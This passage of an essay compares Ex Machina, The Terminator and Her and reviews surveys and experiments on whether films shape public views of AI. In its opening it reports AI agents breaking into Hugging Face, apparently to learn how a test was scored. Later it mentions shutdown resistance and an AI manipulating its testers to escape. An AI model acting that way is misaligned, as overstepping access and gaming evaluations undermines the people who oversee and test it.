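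The nickname Skynet gives a misleading picture of the agents' motive, though. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated the break-in and reported in August 2026 that their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. Neither film character has a motive like that, since Skynet wants to destroy humanity and Ava wants to leave the house. Kellman and Bahr told their readers plainly that the Skynet of the films is not at hand, but many people who saw the nickname did not read that far.

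Examples like these don't show how often journalists cite *Ex Machina*, because a search for the title finds the articles that name it and misses the far larger number that don't. Chilton wrote that "countless" people had mentioned the film in 2022, but he quoted four. A proper count would record every film mentioned in a sample of all AI coverage, and nobody appears to have published one that includes *Ex Machina*. Even that would not show whether readers took anything from the comparison.

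### The three films compared

*The Terminator* (1984), *Her* (2013) and *Ex Machina* differ on almost every point that matters for AI risk.

| | *The Terminator* and *Terminator 2* | *Her* | *Ex Machina* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI wants | To survive, after people try to switch it off | To learn and to love, then to move on | To get out, and perhaps to watch people |
| How it gets power | Force: nuclear weapons, then armed machines | Attachment, without any plan to exploit it | Persuasion, by way of Caleb's attachment, and finally a knife |
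| Its body | None, but it builds killers that look human | None, only a voice | A woman's face on a visibly mechanical body |
| Who suffers | Three billion dead in the first attack | One man with a broken heart, and others like him | Nathan, Kyoko and Caleb |
| The real worry | Weapons that act without human control | Emotional dependence on chatbots | An AI that manipulates its testers in order to escape |

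In *The Terminator*, Skynet attacks after its operators try to shut it down. That motive is plausible, since Bostrom argues that almost any capable AI would have a reason to prevent a shutdown. The army of robots hunting down survivors is harder to defend. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for the London think tank Sapience Project, complained that such stories had taken over the public idea of the "singularity", the point at which machines far more intelligent than people transform the world. He thought they crowded out "subtler and more rational AIs", and gave HAL and Ava as examples.

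Eden mainly argued that researchers fear an indifferent AI that would harm people because they were in its way, while robot-uprising films show one that hates them. He said critics then attack the plot of *The Terminator* and believe they have refuted the researchers. He named articles in The Guardian and Ars Technica that he thought had confused films with serious arguments. But he did not count how often this happened, so his claim about crowding out is an informed impression. The coverage of the Hugging Face break-in, with Skynet in the headline and *Ex Machina* in a list, fits that claim.

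Ava is a good example of the indifference Eden had in mind only if she is a cold planner rather than a frightened captive.

In a 2017 interview with The Verge, Yann LeCun also asked people to stop using the Terminator to talk about AI, but for nearly the opposite reason. Eden thought the image made a serious danger look silly, while LeCun thought machines were nowhere near intelligent enough to justify the fear. Both could be right, because a picture of a metal skull may frighten some readers and make others laugh.

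The Terminator is least misleading in discussions of weapons. Kellman and Bahr recalled that in 2016 Paul Selva, then the American military's second-highest-ranking officer, spoke of "the Terminator conundrum". He meant that armed forces might build machines able to make life-and-death decisions before anyone had agreed on rules for them. Neither Ex Machina nor Her is useful for discussing that problem.

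For the Fortune article *These movies do the best job of accurately capturing AI’s power*, Robison (2023) asked ten AI executives and technologists to choose the film with the most accurate, nuanced or prescient picture of AI. Three chose *Her*. No other film got more than one vote, and nobody chose *Ex Machina* or *The Terminator*.

The three had different reasons. Luis Ceze of OctoML admired the natural conversations and how they led to an emotional bond. Richard Socher of You.com liked the ending, in which the AIs get bored with humans and leave without destroying anyone. He said the film was one reason he invested in Replika, which makes companion chatbots, and in Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents later broke into. A.J. Shankar of Everlaw said he chose it for what Samantha offers as an assistant, not for the romance. She is always on, remembers everything and can read all your messages.

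Fortune's poll is weak evidence about which film best depicts AI risk. Robison asked only ten people, most of whom ran companies selling AI products, and did not ask them about danger. One of them, Nancy Xu of Moonhub, complained that too many films make the public fear AI. Shankar's ideal assistant is also a little alarming, because it would have the kind of access to private life that let Nathan pick Caleb.

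Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the same choice in May 2024. On the day his company presented a version of ChatGPT with a warm, playful speaking voice, he posted a single word, "her". A week later Scarlett Johansson, who voiced Samantha in *Her*, said that she had turned down his request to voice the product and that one of its voices sounded eerily like her own. OpenAI denied imitating her but withdrew the voice. Altman had used the film to advertise the product, and he would probably not have used Ava from *Ex Machina* or Skynet from *The Terminator* in the same way. *Her* is an odd choice too, since Samantha turns out to be in love with hundreds of other people and then leaves.

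*Her* and *Ex Machina* have more in common with each other than with *The Terminator*, because each is about a lonely man who becomes attached to a machine that seems to understand him. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on responsible AI, labelled the AI in *Her* "good" and described *Ex Machina* as a film about manipulation and power in its 2025 list *15 AI movies to add to your summer watchlist*. But Caleb could not have told whether Ava was like the AI in *Her* or was manipulating him until the door locked behind her, and someone confiding in a chatbot today has even less to go on, because there is no face to watch.

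### Ava's face in the news

Editors also use stills of Ava to represent AI in general, without discussing the film. In May 2023 the British magazine Hero ran a still from *Ex Machina* above an item on Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had left Google so that he could speak freely about the technology's dangers. The writer never mentioned the film. Hinton warned about lost jobs, fake images, and "bad actors" who might let robots set their own goals. Only the last has much to do with Ava. The Italian design magazine Domus also used a still from the film as the opening image of *The irresistible rise of AI in 10 must-read articles* (2024).

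Software doesn't look like anything, so editors usually illustrate articles about AI with humanoid robots, very often white or silver ones with a woman's features and some machinery showing. In *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge argued that these machines are white both in the colour of their plastic and in the race that their faces and voices suggest. They gave three explanations: white people in the English-speaking West tend to treat whiteness as the default, they associate it with intelligence and power, and a future with white machines as servants lets them imagine a life of leisure with no people of colour in it.

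Ava fits the pattern, as at least one early reviewer noticed. File 770's *Ex Machina Probes the Mind Within the Machine* said her looks followed a "perversely Caucasian standard of beauty". Garland may have meant viewers to notice too. Nathan's discarded robots include Black and Asian women, his silent servant is Asian, and the robot who walks free is white. A still of Ava alone leaves out this contrast, so readers see only another pale robot.

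This style is older than Ava. The robot in *Metropolis* (1927) had a metal body shaped like a woman's, and the video for Björk's song "All Is Full of Love" (1999) showed white robots with the singer's face and exposed machinery. Azeem Azhar was complaining about white plastic masks on posters and book covers in 2015, too soon for *Ex Machina* to have caused them. Whitehurst had also banned Ava's designers from looking at other robots, which suggests there was already a familiar look to avoid. The film may still have strengthened the style, by making transparent bodies more popular or by giving editors an attractive still that readers recognise. To find out, someone would have to compare news pictures from before and after 2015.

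Better Images of AI, a project that offers editors free alternatives to pictures of humanoid robots, objects that these pictures suggest a machine with a mind of its own and hide the people who build and run the technology. This is a sound objection to Hero's use of Ava, but an editor with a story about a reckless AI company could use a still from *Ex Machina* of Nathan, the man who built her.

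## What surveys and experiments show about films and public views of AI

Journalists who bring up *Ex Machina* assume that readers know it, and people who complain about AI films assume that such films have changed what the public believes. Only evidence about audiences can test either assumption. Discussions of the film's influence tend to run together three claims, which need different kinds of study:

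- People think of the film when someone asks them about AI. An open survey question can show this, provided that the researchers don't suggest any titles.
- People who have seen the film hold different views from people who haven't. A survey can show this by asking about both viewing and opinions, but it can't show why the two groups differ. Someone who already worries about AI may be more likely to buy a ticket.
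- Seeing the film changed people's views. The best test is an experiment that decides at random who watches it and who watches something else. A panel survey, which interviews the same people twice, is weaker but does record whose views moved.

Most of the research concerns other films or science fiction in general, so it bears on *Ex Machina* only indirectly.

### What comes to mind

In March 2020, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked 1,936 American adults for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). The most common answer by far was robots, from 554 people. About one in ten (203) mentioned science fiction. Of these, 35 named the Terminator or Skynet, 15 *I, Robot* or its star Will Smith, 12 Steven Spielberg's *A.I.*, 10 HAL or *2001*, and 5 *Star Trek*. The researchers don't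 list *Ex Machina* among the common answers, so presumably no more than five people named it.

Even the Terminator came first to mind for fewer than 2% of people. But respondents had a single text box and many wrote only a word or two, so the count misses anyone who would have thought of Ava second. After the researchers adjusted for age, politics, education and other factors, people who mentioned science fiction supported AI about as much as everyone else, so thinking of a killer robot first doesn't seem to make someone oppose AI.

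*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a July 2019 survey of 10,005 people in Australia, Canada, the United States, South Korea, France, Brazil, India and Nigeria. The researchers sorted people's feelings about AI into categories, including one for "Skynet or Terminator" alone and another for all other films, shows and books.

Kelley and colleagues also asked where people had learned about AI. Films and television shows came third, at 40%, behind social media (45%) and television reports (42%) and ahead of magazine or online articles (32%) and family and friends (31%). Only 13% mentioned their own experience of using AI products. Kelley and colleagues cite two earlier American surveys. In a 2016 CBS News survey, just 19% had seen none of a list of AI films that included *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. In the other, by Blumberg, 58% said they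 got information about AI from films, television and social media, but that figure doesn't show how many got it from films in particular.

These figures are out of date because they predate ChatGPT. Most people then had little besides films to base their views of AI on, but many can now form an impression by using it.

People can also learn about AI from a film without believing the film. One American told Kelley and colleagues that in science fiction AI "ALWAYS ends badly" and seemed to take this as a forecast. In *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, a focus group study of AI in healthcare, one participant had probably first picked up the idea of AI "from movies like Arnold Schwarzenegger" but took them to show "a fantasy world".

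### Which films people find realistic

*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct study of entertainment and beliefs about AI. The researchers began with focus groups of film students, computer science students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin. The participants watched clips from *Terminator 2*, *2001*, *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, *Her* and two video games, and looked at pictures of friendly robots such as Wall-E. The participants worried more about bias, privacy and surveillance than about doomsday. Nobody thought a person could have an emotional connection with an AI like the one in *Her*, though a few were interested in the idea.

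The researchers used these conversations to write an online survey, which 1,222 people in the United States answered in spring 2020. Quotas kept the sample close to the census on age, education and gender. The survey asked how realistic and how positive the picture of AI was in each of a fixed list of fifteen films, series and games, which did not include *Ex Machina*. Respondents most often called the television series *Black Mirror* realistic (57%), followed by *Her* (54%). Only 35% said the same of the Terminator films.

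Nader and colleagues tested whether people who get their information about AI from entertainment have different beliefs about it, and found that they mostly don't. These people were no more likely than others to think AI could take over the world. They were more likely to think it could replace jobs or carry out surveillance, but so were people who followed the news.

Differences were larger between people who thought entertainment depicts AI realistically and people who thought it doesn't. The percentages below are calculated from the counts that Nader and colleagues published and leave out people who gave neutral answers.

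| Belief | Think entertainment is realistic about AI | Think it is not |
|---|---|---|
| I could have an emotional relationship with an AI | 42% | 15% |
| I am optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% |
| AI can take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI can replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI can run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |

The five-point gap on AI taking over the world matters most for AI risk, but it is also the smallest. Nader and colleagues report it as statistically significant, but on these counts alone it could easily be due to chance. People who find films realistic are also much more hopeful about AI, which counts against the view that films mainly frighten the public.

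These results don't show what causes what. Trusting films may lead people to imagine loving an AI, or people who can already imagine it may find *Her* more believable. The published analysis also doesn't compare people who had seen a given film with people who hadn't, so it doesn't test whether viewers think differently.

Nader and colleagues mention *Ex Machina* once, in their discussion. Men were more likely than women to say that AI can feel emotions and that they could become attached to an AI. Nader and colleagues suggest that stories about men falling for female AIs, "as in *Her* or *Ex Machina*", may be part of the reason. That is possible, but they do not report whether the men who gave these answers had seen either film.

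### Viewers and non-viewers

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, studied whether science fiction makes Americans oppose autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots". According to their summary for the politics site Good Authority, their 2018 paper used a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. Respondents said which films and franchises they had seen from a set of hits that included several about killer robots. Half answered this before giving their views on the weapons, and half afterwards.

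Calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" did not change people's views of them. Asking about science fiction films first also made no difference across the whole sample. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the most devoted fans were even more opposed when the film questions came first.

The order of the questions was random, so the reminder probably did affect the fans' answers. But fans chose what they watched, so they may differ from other people in many ways besides their viewing. Few respondents cited science fiction when they explained their view in their own words. Young and Carpenter concluded that most Americans who dislike these weapons object to the weapons themselves rather than reacting to science fiction.

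Brewer and colleagues could look at change over time, because they interviewed 1,205 of their respondents again about six months later. How often people watched science fiction did not, by itself, predict whether their support for AI had risen or fallen. It did matter in combination with other habits. On a scale from 0 to 4, the researchers' model predicted the following levels of support at the second interview:

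- Among people who regularly followed technology news, 2.89 for regular viewers of science fiction and 2.30 for people who rarely watched it.
- Among science fiction fans, 1.77 for those who regularly talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues and 2.65 for those who didn't.

Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was mostly favourable to AI at the time, made menacing films look exaggerated, while people talking about films focused on the menacing ones because those are more fun to discuss. Both explanations are guesses, and all the combinations together accounted for only about one percentage point of the variation in people's views. The survey question also covered everything from *Star Trek* to Marvel films, so it could not isolate any effect of a quiet drama like *Ex Machina*.

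Negi, Negi and colleagues (2026) make a much bolder claim in *Shaping Machines in Our Image*, published in ShodhKosh, a journal of visual and performing arts. According to the paper's abstract, 67.5% of participants acknowledged science fiction films as "a primary influence" on their views of AI. The participants were 151 students at the Central University of Jammu in India, two thirds of them in computing subjects. They were the 23.8% who replied to a survey link sent by email and WhatsApp, and may well have been those most interested in the topic.

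The survey's questions are a bigger problem than its sample. The 67.5% agreed that films had a significant impact on their views, which is a weaker claim than the one in the abstract. They were also reporting only their own impression, and people are not very good at knowing where their opinions came from. About 14% of the sample said they never watched science fiction.

The statistics are also careless. The paper gives 1 as "strongly agree" and 5 as "strongly disagree", but its average of 3.74 for this question makes sense only if the scale is reversed. It mentions tests comparing groups of students but reports no results from them, yet according to the abstract, films close the knowledge gap between technical and non-technical students. The paper opens with Nathan's line from *Ex Machina* about AIs looking back on us as fossils, but it reports no findings about the film. The students' favourite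 Hollywood film about AI was *The Terminator*. The survey is decent evidence that these students think films influenced them, but it is not good evidence for much else.

### Experiments

*Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that researchers know relatively little about whether stories about AI influence what different publics think. The existing experiments are small, and none of those described here used *Ex Machina*.

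The psychologists Martina Mara and Markus Appel ran one of the first experiments on the subject, reported in *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015). Seventy-five people met Telenoid, a humanlike robot, after reading a short story about it, reading a factual leaflet or reading nothing. Those who had read the story found the robot less eerie and, according to a summary by OnFiction (2015), a blog about the psychology of fiction, more appealing. The result goes against the idea that science fiction generally makes people afraid of machines, although a short story about a robot readers are about to meet is very different from a thriller in which the robot kills her maker.

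Appel, Krause and colleagues went on to test a whole film in *Meaning Through Fiction*. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot & Frank*, a 2012 film about an ageing jewel thief and the robot that looks after him, or a comparison film about time travel. Immediately afterwards, the students who had seen *Robot & Frank* had a clearer idea of what care robots do, by a full point on a five-point scale. About 16 days later, the difference was still 0.97 points. But the *Robot & Frank* viewers were not significantly more willing than the other students to use such a robot at either time.

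So one film can leave a lasting impression of what a technology is for without much changing whether people want it. The lasting effect is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers asked about things the film had shown, such as the chores a robot might do for an old person. With only 56 students, the experiment could also have missed a modest change in willingness to use the robots. Students with a clearer idea of the robots did tend to feel closer to them, and those who felt closer were more willing to use them. But the researchers had not assigned anyone to feel close to a robot, so these links are weaker evidence than the comparison between the two films.

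Appel and colleagues warn that a different film might have had a different effect, especially one in which a new technology is "a dangerous result of human hubris". That is a fair description of *Ex Machina*. They had to exclude six people who had seen or heard of one of their two little-known films, and many more would know *Ex Machina*, so repeating the experiment with it would be harder.

*Portrayals and Perceptions of Cinematic Artificial Intelligence* (Dorfling, 2020), a South African master's dissertation, studied viewers of two films with more conflict, *I, Robot* and *Chappie*, the latter about a police robot that becomes conscious. The films affected viewers' attitudes immediately afterward, but not for long. They had little impact on people's fears and expectations, because viewers used them as "visual aids" for ideas about AI that they had arrived at elsewhere. If *Ex Machina*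 works the same way, it helps people picture a worry they already had.

Stills from films, as well as whole films, may affect how people view AI. Brewer and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment, by several of the same researchers, that paired pictures of AI with different messages about it. Support for AI was lowest among people who saw menacing pictures, such as Skynet or Ultron, with a warning about AI getting out of control, and highest among those who saw friendly robots with a message about progress. Editors do something similar when they put a picture of Ava above an article, but her face is not obviously menacing, so we can't assume it would have the same effect as a picture of Skynet.

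### How many people saw it

A film can directly change the minds only of people who watch it. Ex Machina grossed $38 million worldwide, which is about 4.5 million cinema tickets at $8.50 each, roughly the average American price in 2015. Prices differ between countries, so the true number could be a million or two higher.

*Terminator 2* took roughly $500 million in 1991, when an American ticket cost a little over $4. Dividing the takings by that price gives about 120 million tickets, more than 25 times as many as for *Ex Machina*. Neither estimate includes home viewing. That is a serious omission for *Ex Machina*, which many people must have found later on disc or by streaming, but *Terminator 2* has had 24 more years of television repeats and rentals.

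The small audience makes the film hard to study. It sold about three million tickets in the United States, so a survey the size of Brewer and colleagues' would include only around two dozen people who saw it at the cinema. Home viewers would add to that number, but researchers comparing viewers with non-viewers would still do better to recruit people who had seen the film than to rely on a general sample.

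### Current opinion

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026). *Ex Machina* can't have produced that majority on its own. If each of its three million American cinema tickets had gone to a different adult, and all of them had come out worried, they would account for about one of those 73 percentage points. Home viewing would raise that maximum, but viewers have also had nearly twelve years of other films, news and conversations that could have worried them. The poll came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which gave people a more recent reason for concern than the film.

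Evidence on machine consciousness from these studies is older and more limited. In Nader and colleagues' 2020 survey, 87 of 1,222 people, or 7%, chose "feel emotion" from a list of things that AI can do. The film, by then five years old, had evidently not convinced many people that the machines around them had feelings, but it never suggests that they do. Ava is far beyond any AI of the time, and someone could believe that a future Ava would be conscious without believing the same of a voice assistant. Opinion may well have shifted since 2020, but it would be hard to credit the film with that, because anyone with a chatbot can now try something like the Garland test.
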